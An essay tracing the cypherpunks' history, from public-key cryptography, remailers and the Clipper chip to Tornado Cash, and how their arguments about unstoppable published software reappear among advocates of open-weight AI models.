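# The cypherpunks and their influence on advocates of open AI models

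## Who the cypherpunks were and what they built

The cypherpunks were a loose group of programmers, mathematicians, lawyers and political activists who from 1992 onwards promoted strong cryptography, meaning encryption that nobody, including governments, can practically break without the key. They met in person around San Francisco Bay but talked much more often on an email list. They wanted anyone with a computer to be able to write and pay in private, and most of them expected to achieve this by giving away software, whether or not doing so was legal. Some advocates of open-weight AI models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download and run, cite the cypherpunks as forerunners and the fight over encryption as a precedent. The history of that fight is more complicated than programmers publishing their code and the government giving up.

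### Public keys and the dossier society

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key without anyone copying it on the way. Public-key encryption removes that need. Each user has a public key to share and a private key to keep secret. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, and only the private key unlocks it. The keys can also be used in reverse to sign a message. If the public key unlocks it, the holder of the private key must have locked it.

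A small example using RSA, the best-known scheme, shows how this can work. The recipient multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Working out the secret exponent, 7, requires knowing the two primes. They are easy to find for 33, but there is no known practical way to find them for a well-chosen product 600 digits long.

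Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT developed the RSA method a year later. The political scientist Thomas Rid (2016) recounts that a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency, had found the same method in 1973, but the agency kept it secret. Its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), tried to stop the academic work from spreading. *Crypto Rebels*, Steven Levy's 1993 cover story for Wired magazine, describes a 1977 letter in which an NSA employee warned people bound for a cryptography symposium that taking part might break arms regulations.

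David Chaum, a cryptographer trained at Berkeley, worried about shops and banks as much as spies. In *Security without Identification*, Chaum (1985) warned of a "dossier society" in which computers could infer people's habits, movements and associations from ordinary purchases. Encrypting the content of messages would not prevent this, since phone companies and mail systems also record who contacts whom and when. He proposed that organisations stop identifying people. A customer would use a different pseudonym with each organisation, generated by a card-sized computer that she owned and controlled, so that no two organisations could match up their records of her. Chaum also meant to protect the organisations, which could each limit a person to one pseudonym and hold her to account for abusing it.

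Chaum invented the blind signature for payments. The customer's computer picks a long random serial number for a coin, disguises it by multiplying in a second random factor, and sends the result to the bank. The bank signs the disguised number without seeing the original and takes a dollar from the customer's account. The customer's computer then divides out the random factor, which leaves a valid bank signature on the original serial number. Rid compares this to signing a letter through a sealed envelope with carbon paper. When a shop hands in the coin, the bank can check its signature and confirm that the number hasn't been spent before, but it cannot tell which customer withdrew the coin.

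Chaum never joined the cypherpunks, though they took much of their agenda from him. Levy credits him with first proposing anonymous remailers as well as digital cash. In *The Cyphernomicon*, the group's long list of frequently asked questions, May (1994) told newcomers to read Chaum's 1985 article alongside four novels.

### The first meeting and the list

In May 1992 Eric Hughes, who had studied mathematics at Berkeley, went to Santa Cruz to look for a house. He spent three days talking about protocols and anonymous systems with Tim May, a physicist who had retired early from Intel on his stock options. Both were impatient because Chaum's designs were about ten years old and there was still no digital cash to use. They decided to get people together, and Hughes hosted the first gathering that September.

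Accounts of the early meetings vary. Anderson's *Cypherpunk Ethics* describes about 20 activists in a Berkeley-area living room, while Rid describes 16 people meeting every Saturday in an office near Palo Alto. Hughes (1992), welcoming people to the new mailing list, announced the second meeting for 10 October at the offices of Cygnus, a software company that John Gilmore had co-founded. So the office meeting was probably the second one, and the meetings were monthly, as May also remembered.

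The group spent the first morning on basics. In the afternoon they played a game in which they traded information and digital money, using envelopes as encrypted messages. Hughes was pleased that resellers and reputations had emerged without being planned. May also read out his forecast of "crypto anarchy", a society in which encrypted, anonymous dealings escape the law. He posted the forecast to the list that November as *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1992).

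By coincidence, version 2.0 of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) came out the same week, and everyone at the meeting got a copy. The program put public-key encryption on ordinary personal computers. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear protester, had released the first version in June 1991 after missing five mortgage payments to finish it. According to *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022), he gave it away because a surveillance bill was being drafted and he wanted strong encryption to be so common that nobody could take it back. PGP was overseas within a day. For version 2.0, he arranged distribution from New Zealand into the United States so that nobody could accuse him of exporting it.

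Jude Milhon, an editor at the magazine Mondo 2000, gave the group its name at one of the early meetings when she told attendees they were "just a bunch of cypherpunks", a pun on cipher and the science-fiction genre cyberpunk. Gilmore, who had made his money as the fifth employee of Sun Microsystems, hosted the mailing list on his own machine. The programmer Hugh Daniel set it up, and Hughes administered it.

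The list had about 100 members by November 1992, according to Rid. May estimated that it had 500 to 700 in September 1994, down from a peak above 700 after some outages. Ramiro and de Queiroz give a figure of nearly a thousand for the 1990s but don't specify a year, and estimates for 1997 run as high as 2,000. The figures vary partly because the list grew and partly because many people joined, were overwhelmed by the mail and left. Traffic is easier to establish. Levy reported more than 50 messages a day in early 1993, and May reported 30 to 60 a day in 1994. Gilmore later counted 24,575 messages between December 1996 and March 1999, or about 30 a day. By then the list had moved from his machine to several linked servers, a change that cryptoanarchy.wiki's *Cypherpunks Mailing List Archive* dates to 1997. About 200 people wrote most of the posts. Despite the slogan "Cypherpunks write code",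 May estimated that fewer than one member in ten wrote any serious code.

He described them as "a lot of radical libertarians, some anarcho-capitalists, and even a few socialists". (Anarcho-capitalists would leave everything to the market, including courts and police.) In February 1993 he had guessed that half the list was strongly libertarian or anarchist and a fifth liberal or leftist. Perry Metzger, an anarchist himself, objected in 1994 to outsiders describing the whole group as anarchist, since many members were openly hostile to anarchism. Phil Karn, an engineer, disliked the talk of overthrowing governments and thought good cryptography would make for good government.

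May thought the list's members were motivated partly by personal privacy, which nearly everybody liked, but mainly by a desire to weaken governments' power to coerce and tax. He expected conventional liberals to balk once they saw what untraceable income would do to welfare programmes. Nearly all members agreed that the state should leave encryption alone, but they shared little else.

### A message through two remailers

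The tool most fairly credited to the group was the remailer, a server that removes the sender's identity from an email and forwards the message. According to May, Hughes wrote the first cypherpunk remailer in a weekend and spent the first day learning the programming language. Anyone who uses a single remailer has to trust its operator, who can see both sender and recipient. Later versions could decrypt mail that users had encrypted with the server's public key, which let people chain several remailers together.

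Suppose Alice wants to write to Carol, a journalist, through remailers that two different people run.

1. Alice encrypts her text with Carol's public key. She adds Carol's address and encrypts the bundle with the second remailer's key. Then she adds the second remailer's address and encrypts everything again with the first remailer's key.
2. The first remailer receives the package and takes off the outer layer. Inside are the second remailer's address and a block of gibberish. The server discards the header with Alice's name and sends the block on. Its operator can learn that Alice sent something and where it went next, but cannot see Carol's address or the text.
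3. The second remailer takes off the next layer, finds Carol's address and delivers what remains. Its operator can learn that some user of the first remailer has written to Carol. Alice's name never reaches this machine.
4. Carol opens the last layer with her private key. She knows which server delivered the message, and about the sender she knows whatever Alice chose to write.

To identify Alice through the servers, an attacker has to persuade or compel both operators, and both must have kept records. It is easier to watch the network traffic. An eavesdropper can see a message arrive at a remailer and a slightly smaller one leave seconds later, and can match the two without breaking any encryption. May's list of projects for 1994 included padding messages, delaying and batching them, and running remailers at no fewer than ten sites in five countries to counter this attack. The later Mixmaster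 remailers made all packets the same size and shuffled their order.

People talked a lot about digital cash, but it did not arrive. May thought remailers had spread faster because they handled plain text and their purpose was clear. He estimated that PGP, remailers and their variants took up 98 per cent of the online debate about products.

### Export controls and the Clipper chip

American law did not restrict encryption at home, but it classed encryption for export as a munition, on the same list as tanks and bombers, and sellers needed a licence. From 1992 companies could readily export certain products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values, few enough for a well-funded agency to try them all. The government's own standard cipher, DES, had 56-bit keys, which take about 65,000 (2^16) times as long to search. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation,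 a digital-rights group that Gilmore had co-founded, built a machine for $200,000 that could find a DES key in days.

The rule also affected software sold in the United States. Levy explained that companies like Microsoft and Apple saw no profit in making two versions of a program, so it was easier to sell Americans the one with weak encryption. Individuals risked investigation too. In February 1993 two customs officials questioned Zimmermann about how PGP had left the country, and prosecutors did not drop the investigation until January 1996.

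The other policy was key escrow, a scheme in which copies of encryption keys are stored so that the government can read messages when authorised. May had warned the list about it in October 1992. In April 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Its cipher used 80-bit keys and was strong, but every chip had a unique built-in key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the built-in key. Investigators with legal authority could record the call, obtain the two halves, decrypt the block and listen.

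The case for escrow was serious. Dorothy Denning, a cryptographer at Georgetown University, had argued before the announcement that communication systems closed to court-ordered wiretaps would become "sanctuaries for criminality". Levy, who plainly liked the cypherpunks, granted that she had a point. The same codes would serve both journalists and mobsters. But escrow brought back what Diffie had set out to remove, a third party whom users had to trust with their keys.

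### Why both policies ended

Clipper failed quickly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher who took part in the list, found that a checksum of only 16 bits protected the block carrying the call key. A user could feed the chip made-up blocks until it accepted one, after about 65,000 tries on average, and then use strong encryption that investigators could not open. Civil-liberties groups and much of the computer industry already opposed the chip, and few private customers wanted it. That summer Vice President Al Gore signalled a retreat in a letter to a member of Congress, and May was apologising by September that much of what he had written on Clipper was of historical interest only. Further escrow proposals followed and also failed.

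Export controls lasted longer. At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration took most encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

Lawsuits had challenged the export controls for years, though no final judgment ever struck them down. Karn sued in 1994 after the State Department allowed him to export a cryptography textbook but refused a licence for a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, backed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. A second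 appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, but only in April 2000, after the rules had changed.

Businesses had meanwhile lobbied Congress to relax the rules, and software companies complained that foreign rivals were taking their customers. By 1999 more than half the House of Representatives had signed on to a bill that would relax them.

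People who were close to these events disagree about who deserves the credit. Open Casebook describes a broad coalition of technologists and civil libertarians in which the cypherpunks were one wing. When Levy published a book on the subject, a reader who admitted to being an old friend of Gilmore's complained on The WELL's *Inkwell*, an online forum, that Levy had focused on the industry and given the activists too small a part. The dates partly support Levy. PGP was abroad in June 1991, and the export rules lasted more than eight years after its release, so publishing the code was not enough to end them, though it did undermine the case for keeping them. Levy reported in 1993 that strong encryption was on sale in the streets of Moscow, so the controls were costing American firms sales without keeping the product from foreigners. It was mostly companies that made this argument in Washington,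 but the cypherpunks and Zimmermann had supplied much of the evidence.

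## The argument that published software escapes the law

PGP had spread abroad long before the export rules changed, and some cypherpunks concluded from such cases that the law hardly matters once a program is published. Hughes and May each wrote a manifesto around this idea, Hughes mainly to defend privacy and May to forecast that governments would lose much of their power.

### Hughes on privacy and code

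Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993, begins by distinguishing privacy from secrecy. A secret is something a person wants nobody to know, whereas privacy is "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". Someone can buy a magazine with cash without giving the clerk a name. An email provider needs to know where to deliver a message and how much the customer owes, but not what the message says.

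Hughes looked to software to protect privacy because of his views on free speech. Anyone who deals with you can remember the dealing and talk about it. He didn't want laws against such talk, since he thought free speech even more fundamental to an open society than privacy. Nor did he expect companies and governments to keep quiet out of kindness when they gain by talking. He therefore wanted people to reveal as little as possible by using encryption, anonymous mail and electronic money, with digital signatures for when they wanted to prove who they were. He objected to any regulation of encryption because he considered it "fundamentally a private act" that takes information out of the public realm.

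The cypherpunks would therefore write the tools and publish them, free for anyone in the world to use. Hughes was confident that "software can't be destroyed" and that nobody could shut down a system spread widely enough. He added that laws against cryptography reach only as far as a nation's border and "the arm of its violence". He thought people should withhold personal information because it spreads once somebody else has it, and that cypherpunks should release their programs for the same reason.

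Hughes's best-known line is "Cypherpunks write code". According to May, Hughes meant that getting working programs into use mattered more than talking about how things ought to be. The programs could be rough, since people would learn from a flawed prototype. In July 1994 Sandy Sandfort, another list member, interpreted the slogan much more broadly, as a metaphorical call for "unilateral effective action as an individual" that need not involve programming. His examples were searching the rubbish of the company behind the Clipper chip and anonymously releasing whatever turned up, or setting up an offshore digital bank.

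A list post titled *cypherpunks write code* (1994) likened the phrase to the feminist slogan "the personal is the political" and to direct action by environmentalists and animal-rights campaigners. Hughes (1994), in *Popular opposition doesn't mean privacy is lost*, thought people could engage in direct action and ordinary politics at the same time, though only politics required them to be polite.

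### May's forecast

May had written *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in mid-1988, four years before the group existed, and handed it out that year at a cryptography conference and a hackers' conference. It opened with a parody of Marx and Engels in which crypto anarchy was the spectre haunting the world. May predicted that people would soon trade and sign contracts over encrypted networks without learning each other's legal names, relying on reputations that would matter far more than credit ratings did. Governments would find it much harder to tax and regulate what they could not trace, just as medieval guilds had lost power after the invention of printing. He expected the technology to be "economically feasible and essentially unstoppable" within ten years.

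May expected the state to object that encryption helped drug dealers and tax evaders and endangered national security, and he wrote that many of these concerns "will be valid". He predicted a trade in national secrets and stolen material, and even markets for assassination and extortion. He thought none of this would stop crypto anarchy from spreading.

May also coined the phrase "the Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse" for the terrorists, paedophiles, drug dealers and money launderers he expected officials and newspapers to bring up whenever they wanted to restrict the internet. He objected to politicians using these criminals as a reason to restrict everybody. People sometimes use the phrase to suggest that such dangers are imaginary, but May can't have meant that, given what he had conceded in 1988.

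By 1994 May had condensed the forecast into what he called the Crypto Anarchy Principle. He argued that if outsiders cannot trace a transaction or link a pseudonym to a person, they cannot force anyone to take part, so only voluntary dealings remain. He knew that this would not cover all of life ("You can't eat cyberspace"), but he thought much consulting and programming could move beyond the law's reach. He had come to despise democracy as mob rule, and he welcomed the prospect that strong cryptography would let individuals choose which laws to follow, at least online.

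### Four premises

Neither man set out his reasoning as a formal argument. Put together from the manifestos and the list, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can recall a program once copies have spread.
2. A country's laws stop at its border, so people elsewhere will supply whatever it bans.
3. Restrictions therefore bind mainly people who obey the law, while criminals get the tool anyway.
4. The freedom people gain from the tool outweighs the harm that some of them will do with it.

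The conclusion is that programmers should build such tools and publish them without asking permission.

If the first three premises are true, a ban will work badly. They don't show that anyone ought to publish, since something that is impossible to ban may still be better left unmade. Hughes tended to avoid this question. When people on the list asked whether there should be any limits on cryptography, May answered no, and then reported Hughes's view that it was more useful to find ways of making the question moot. But a programmer still has to decide whether releasing something will do more good than harm.

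May weighed the harms and benefits in an extreme way. He wrote that nuclear terrorism might destroy a few cities and that this "may be a small price to pay" for bringing down welfare states that had started so many wars. He also said he would not be sorry to see people use assassination markets against members of Congress. Few readers will accept the fourth premise on those terms, and May himself expected the cypherpunk agenda to outrage ordinary citizens. His better argument was that the real crimes are acts like murder and kidnapping. Encryption helps plotters only in the way a private house or a quiet voice does, and nobody would ban those. This argument is persuasive for a tool that hides a plan but doesn't help the plotters carry it out.

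Some of the premises are also in tension with each other. If somebody abroad would soon have published the same program, an author who publishes it today does little extra harm but also adds little freedom. And if nobody can recall the copies, she cannot withdraw the program if she finds she misjudged the harm.

May also quoted Sandfort's more modest case for encryption, which was that it did not have to be "totally bullet proof" so long as it made eavesdroppers work harder and pay more to read people's messages. The same standard ought to apply to laws. A restriction that leaves every copy of a program in place can still succeed if it makes the program inconvenient or frightening to use.

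### Finney's objection

Hal Finney, a cypherpunk and programmer who had worked on PGP, disputed the argument on 2 January 1994 in a reply to Mike Ingle, who wrote the disk-encryption program SecureDrive. Ingle had claimed that no government could ban a book once one person had typed or scanned it into a computer. "Technological gains are permanent", Ingle wrote, and politics was useful only for holding governments off until the tools were ready.

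In *Politics vs Technology*, Finney complained that this view was fast becoming dogma. Zimmermann might face ten years in prison over PGP's export, and Finney asked whether anyone knew how to escape from jail into cyberspace. He thought SecureDrive was a terrific program, but a user whom investigators ordered to hand over her key would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. Lawyers disagreed about whether that covered encryption keys. Finney argued that if Clipper failed, it would be because people had defeated it politically.

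Finney also questioned the claim that governments could not ban books. PGP was legal in the United States, but sites offering it for download and servers listing people's public keys had been steadily closing. It was easy to get overseas only because its American patent problems did not apply there. He asked readers to imagine a broad group of countries outlawing encryption without key escrow and restricting network access to any country that promoted such encryption. A copy on a distant machine would then be of little help to most people.

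Finney concluded that "there are no shortcuts". He argued that people would end up with the kind of society most of them wanted, so anyone who wanted privacy had to persuade the rest that it was worth having. May called these arguments cogent and printed the conclusion in *The Cyphernomicon*. But they conflicted with his deepest hope for cryptography, which he valued because it might take decisions away from the majority.

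Finney was not right about everything, since the flaw that Blaze found in Clipper a few months later did technical as well as political damage. But his main point, that the law can reach people even when it cannot reach software, is hard to answer. Donald (1994), in *Morality masks technical ignorance*, put it more bluntly that December. He told the list that public-key cryptography is "totally ineffective against rubber hoses", meaning that someone can beat the key out of you. He thought the cypherpunks therefore had to win the moral argument for privacy, or their opponents would win by talking about terrorists and paedophiles.

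Hughes had conceded something similar in his manifesto, in a passage that seems at odds with the lines about indestructible software. He wrote that for privacy to be widespread "it must be part of a social contract", and that it extends only as far as other people cooperate. Part of the reason is technical. A remailer with one user hides nobody, because anyone watching knows who sent the messages that come out.

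### A remailer in Helsinki

The most popular remailer of the 1990s, anon.penet.fi, tested these claims. Johan Helsingius, known online as Julf, ran it from Finland in his spare time. It was free, needed no special software and let people reply to an anonymous sender. By 1996 it had more than half a million users and carried about 7,500 messages a day. To deliver replies, Helsingius had to keep a database matching each pseudonym to a real email address.

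Helsingius had chosen Finland to get away from American lawsuits, a choice in line with the second premise, but this did not work for long. In March 1993, the month of Hughes's manifesto, he announced in *anon.penet.fi bites the dust* (Julf, 1993) that he was blocking anonymous posts to newsgroups after almost five months. He wrote that there were "always going to be ways to stop" something so controversial. Anonymous posting later resumed, and lawyers for the Church of Scientology then tried to identify some of its users. *The Church of Scientology vs. anon.penet.fi* (Newman, 1996) dates their first demand for a name, made through Interpol and the Finnish police, to February 1995, and Helsingius had to comply.

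The church returned the next year, claiming that documents someone had posted through the service infringed its copyright. On 22 August 1996 a Helsinki court ordered Helsingius to reveal the sender's address. On 30 August he announced that he was closing the remailer. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Internet Figure Pulls Plug on His Anonymity Service*, that he would otherwise be "running to the courtroom all the time", because suspicion of even a minor crime would be enough to unmask a user. An appeal court suspended the order three weeks later, according to the press release *Johan Helsingius Gets Injunction in Scientology Case* (1996), but he had already shut the service.

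Days before the closure, the London newspaper The Observer had linked Helsingius to child pornography, one of May's Horsemen, calling him a middleman for 90 per cent of all such material on the internet. *Johan Helsingius closes his Internet remailer* (1996) reported that Finnish police had investigated the claim and found it groundless. Helsingius had set the remailer to refuse pictures a year earlier. He denied that the article had led him to close it, though he said that three years of unjustified accusations had affected his job and private life.

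The case does not refute Hughes's claim about dispersed systems, because anon.penet.fi was centralized. The only record linking pseudonyms to people was on a computer in Helsingius's home, and the church's lawyers could end the service by putting pressure on him alone. About 40 other remailers kept running. Those that people could chain together were harder to attack but also harder to use, and hundreds of thousands of people had preferred the easier service.

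Not every ally of the cypherpunks regretted this kind of pressure. Esther Dyson, who chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the Los Angeles Times that anonymity could do far more damage online than in any other medium. She thought there had to be some way to identify people, and that the difficulty was doing so while protecting unpopular opinions.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash comes much closer to being software that nobody can shut down. It is a cryptocurrency mixer, a service that hides the link between a payment's sender and receiver. These links are otherwise easy to trace on Ethereum, the network it mainly serves, because every transaction appears on a public ledger. Tornado Cash runs as a set of smart contracts, programs that the network's computers execute automatically.

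A user deposits a fixed sum, say one ether, in the contract, along with a scrambled version of a secret number. Later, from a fresh address, she sends the contract a mathematical proof that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The contract pays out one ether and records a marker so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice. If 100 people have each deposited one ether, an observer who knows nothing else has a one in 100 chance of matching the withdrawal to the right deposit. This resembles Chaum's digital cash, but without a bank. The developers eventually gave up their power to alter the main contracts, so they could not have shut those contracts down even under a court order.

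In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, barring Americans from using it, and Dutch police arrested one of its three founders, the Russian developer Alexey Pertsev. The mixer's contracts kept running. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. De Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the judiciary's own summary, traces at least $1.2 billion in the mixer to 36 thefts. Pertsev had argued that users were responsible for any abuse and that the design left him unable to prevent it. The judges replied that he had chosen the design and should have built in the power to act against abuse if he had wanted it.

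That reasoning uses the first premise against the programmer, because the court treated the lack of an off switch as his own decision. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, by the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, reports that Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, answered it at a conference in 2026. She said that nobody prosecutes a carmaker over a getaway car, and asked whether a developer must answer for ever for what strangers do with code he cannot change. Her question is fair, but the judges also relied on what Pertsev did after the first release. He knew from chat groups that thieves were using the mixer, and he kept improving it until his arrest.

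American prosecutors also described Tornado Cash as a business. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that Pertsev's co-founder Roman Storm paid for infrastructure, promoted the mixer and kept running it after learning that North Korean hackers used it. The founders cashed out more than $12 million. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

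Both cases remain open. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) gives 26 April 2027 as the start of the retrial on the undecided charges. When the judge set that date, she had not ruled on Storm's request for acquittal. Pertsev has been out of detention since early 2025, and his supporters hope for an appeal hearing in 2027. Neither prosecution has settled whether a person commits a crime by publishing such code if they then have no further involvement with it.

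Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions in court, and on 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court agreed with them that contracts nobody can change are not "property" under the sanctions law (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2024). In this case the developers' loss of control helped the software's users, but the ruling depended on the wording of a statute that Congress could amend. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

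The contracts kept running throughout the sanctions, but far fewer people used them. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found an immediate and lasting drop in transaction volume and user diversity. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found the same sustained fall across three blockchains, with a partial recovery after the sanctions ended.

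The sanctions also changed who used the mixer. *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, a study by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that before the sanctions about 14 per cent of depositors had received funds from centralised exchanges, which have to check their customers' identities. Afterwards deposits from this group almost vanished, while the total value held in the mixer grew. Wenbin Wu, one of the researchers, concluded that the sanctions had mainly deterred people who follow the rules, while criminals adapted. This directly supports the third premise.

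It also supports Hughes's remark about cooperation. A mixer hides each user among the others, so when honest people leave, those who remain have less cover and look more suspicious. The Treasury weakened the tool without removing any of its code. Many users have since turned to mixers with some built-in controls. According to Cambridge figures for 2025, reported in NewsBTC's *Crypto mixing is back and criminals adapted faster than the rules did*, Railgun, which screens deposits against lists of flagged addresses, handled 71 per cent of mixer transactions and Tornado Cash about 25 per cent. The lists lag behind new thefts, so some stolen money still gets through.

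## Who carried the ideas into the debate over open AI models

Many defenders of open-weight models sound like Hughes or May without necessarily having gotten their ideas from the cypherpunks. People can learn from ordinary experience that published files are hard to recall. Some people have firmer links to the cypherpunks. At least two members of the mailing list went on to work on or write about AI, and others cite the cypherpunks, or the fight over encryption, as a model for what they are doing now. These people disagree about AI, and one of the best known has suggested a way to switch off most of the world's computing power for a year or two.

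### Two members of the list

Perry Metzger is the clearest personal link between the cypherpunks and the debate over open AI models. In the 1994 FAQ, May quoted his response to the news that the US government had tested radiation on people without their knowledge. Metzger concluded that no government "deserves the blind trust of its citizens" and that people must therefore protect their own privacy. About thirty years later, he was chairman of the Alliance for the Future, a Washington group that opposes licensing and new regulators for AI. The group's *About Us* page also lists Guillaume Verdon as a board member. Verdon is a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and advocates developing AI as fast as possible.

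In its manifesto, the Alliance for the Future describes AI as a process, "more like mathematical equations, programming languages, or speech" than like oil or shovels. The group argues that nearly every company will use AI, so regulating it would mean officials deciding what software people may download and what formulas they may write down. It says fraud and identity theft should be illegal whatever tool the criminal uses. When someone writes a C++ program to rob people, the courts punish that person, not the inventors of C++. May made a very similar argument about murder and kidnapping, and he likewise called the use of cryptography "merely the manipulation of symbols".

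The manifesto's examples don't fit this rule very well. It lists cars and electricity among the technologies whose abuses people have dealt with by banning the bad action, but governments also license drivers and set safety standards for cars and wiring. The manifesto also claims that the United States has banned nuclear energy, but the country runs more than 90 reactors.

The Alliance is closer to Finney than to May on the need for political work. It set out to persuade lawmakers, which Finney had told the cypherpunks they could not avoid doing. Its manifesto quotes the investor Peter Thiel warning against the idea that technology has "a momentum or will of its own" and will make people free whatever happens in politics. May's forecast came close to stating that idea.

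Wei Dai, another list member, described b-money in 1998, a design for anonymous digital cash that the Bitcoin paper later cited. He opened the description by saying that May's crypto anarchy fascinated him. He later wrote on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, that he had become somewhat disillusioned with crypto anarchy by the time he finished the design. Much of his writing since then has been about the dangers of AI. He worries, among other things, that people will build very powerful systems before they understand their own values well enough to guide those systems. Two people are too few to generalise from, but their differences show that belonging to the list did not commit anyone to a particular view of AI.

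### The encryption fight as a precedent

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese labs. Within days, people were comparing the dispute to the one over encryption.

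Coin Center, a Washington group that defends cryptocurrency, made the fullest comparison of open AI with strong encryption and cryptocurrency. In *America Should Out-Open China*, Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026) call the three "fronts in the same fight" over whether lawful technology may exist without a chokepoint where a government can impose control. Their main evidence is the Clipper chip, whose encryption Washington could open. They argue that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose it, and that strong encryption was already spreading around the world. They conclude that safety rules which bind defenders but not attackers are "friendly fire".

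These are the second and third premises of the cypherpunk argument, and the essay also has a version of the fourth. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues accept that open tools will help criminals as well as dissidents, but consider concentrated power even more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates". That comparison is rather easy to make, but people who worry about open weights are often thinking of pandemics. May, unlike the essay, included nuclear terrorism among the harms he weighed.

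The essay also defends the CLARITY Act, a bill in Congress, because it would protect developers who have no power over what users do with their software. On this view, someone who cannot stop a transaction should not be held responsible for it. The Dutch judges who convicted Pertsev over Tornado Cash disagreed.

Coin Center's essay makes its link to the crypto wars explicit, though it never uses the word "cypherpunk". Van Valkenburgh and colleagues also have partly different aims from May, who thought "the end of governments as we know them today" was at issue. They like Bitcoin as a way out of state money, but they also want open models to spread American influence and digital dollars to extend the reach of the US currency.

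Others remember the encryption fight first-hand. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) recalls buying a CD of the OpenBSD operating system from Sri Lanka about 25 years ago. It came with a T-shirt showing the source code of an encryption program, which programmers had written in Germany, out of reach of American export controls. He sees the same impulse behind those controls and a June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department, which required an American AI lab to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff in California, could use its newest models.

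The order looks a lot like the old export rules and is their closest revival. But it applied to a closed model from Anthropic, which does not release its weights. Weeraman also grants that not all of the worry about AI is for show.

"I am a cypherpunk", Juan Benet, who created the file-sharing network IPFS, told a conference of Ethereum developers in Buenos Aires (Benet, 2025). In the talk, *How to be cypherpunk*, he retold the movement's history from the first public-key papers to the prosecution of Roman Storm, and said the mailing list had mattered more than most of the code its members wrote.

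When he turned to AI, Benet asked the audience to work on mass surveillance, on robots that somebody might hack or use to coerce people, and on the laws and ethics that humans and AIs will need to live together. He did not mention open weights. A cypherpunk of the 1990s would have recognised the problem of mass surveillance at once. Solving the third problem would mean writing new rules, and it's hard to imagine May asking for those.

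### Private AI on a personal machine

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has taken up Hughes's concern with privacy more than May's hope of escaping the law. In 2023 he called for Ethereum to become cypherpunk again. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he described how he was trying to use AI without letting any company see his data. He fears that just as encrypted messaging has become normal, people are undoing that gain in privacy by feeding their "entire life to cloud-based AI".

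He responded by running Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a laptop with a high-end graphics card. The version with 35 billion parameters produced about 90 tokens (fragments of words) a second, well above the 50 he considers tolerable. He kept the model in a sandbox where it could access only the files he chose. He also wrote a program that lets the model read his messages but requires his approval before it sends anything to another person.

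The setup has limits. The local model kept making mistakes when he asked it for a difficult piece of cryptographic code, so he eventually gave the job to Anthropic's Claude, which got it right the first time. He also warns that an open-weight model may contain a backdoor that its makers trained into it. Downloading the weights doesn't reveal what the makers trained the model to do, although it does stop them from reading users' questions.

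When a task needs a stronger remote model, Buterin wants a local model to remove private details from the request first. The request would then travel through a mixnet, a chain of servers that hides where traffic comes from, much as remailers did for email. He also proposes a way to pay for each request without letting the provider identify the sender or link two requests to the same customer. Chaum wanted the same protection for dealings with shops and banks in 1985, so the cypherpunks influenced the design here as well as the rhetoric.

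Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, whose earlier writing on Bitcoin covers the cypherpunks, makes a similar case for people in more danger. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) starts with a dissident planning a protest on her laptop at night. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. She may also lack a bank card that the company accepts. A model running on her own laptop avoids these problems. Gladstein says the foundation has worked with dozens of activists over the past year, who have used AI to build tools such as apps for the families of jailed dissidents.

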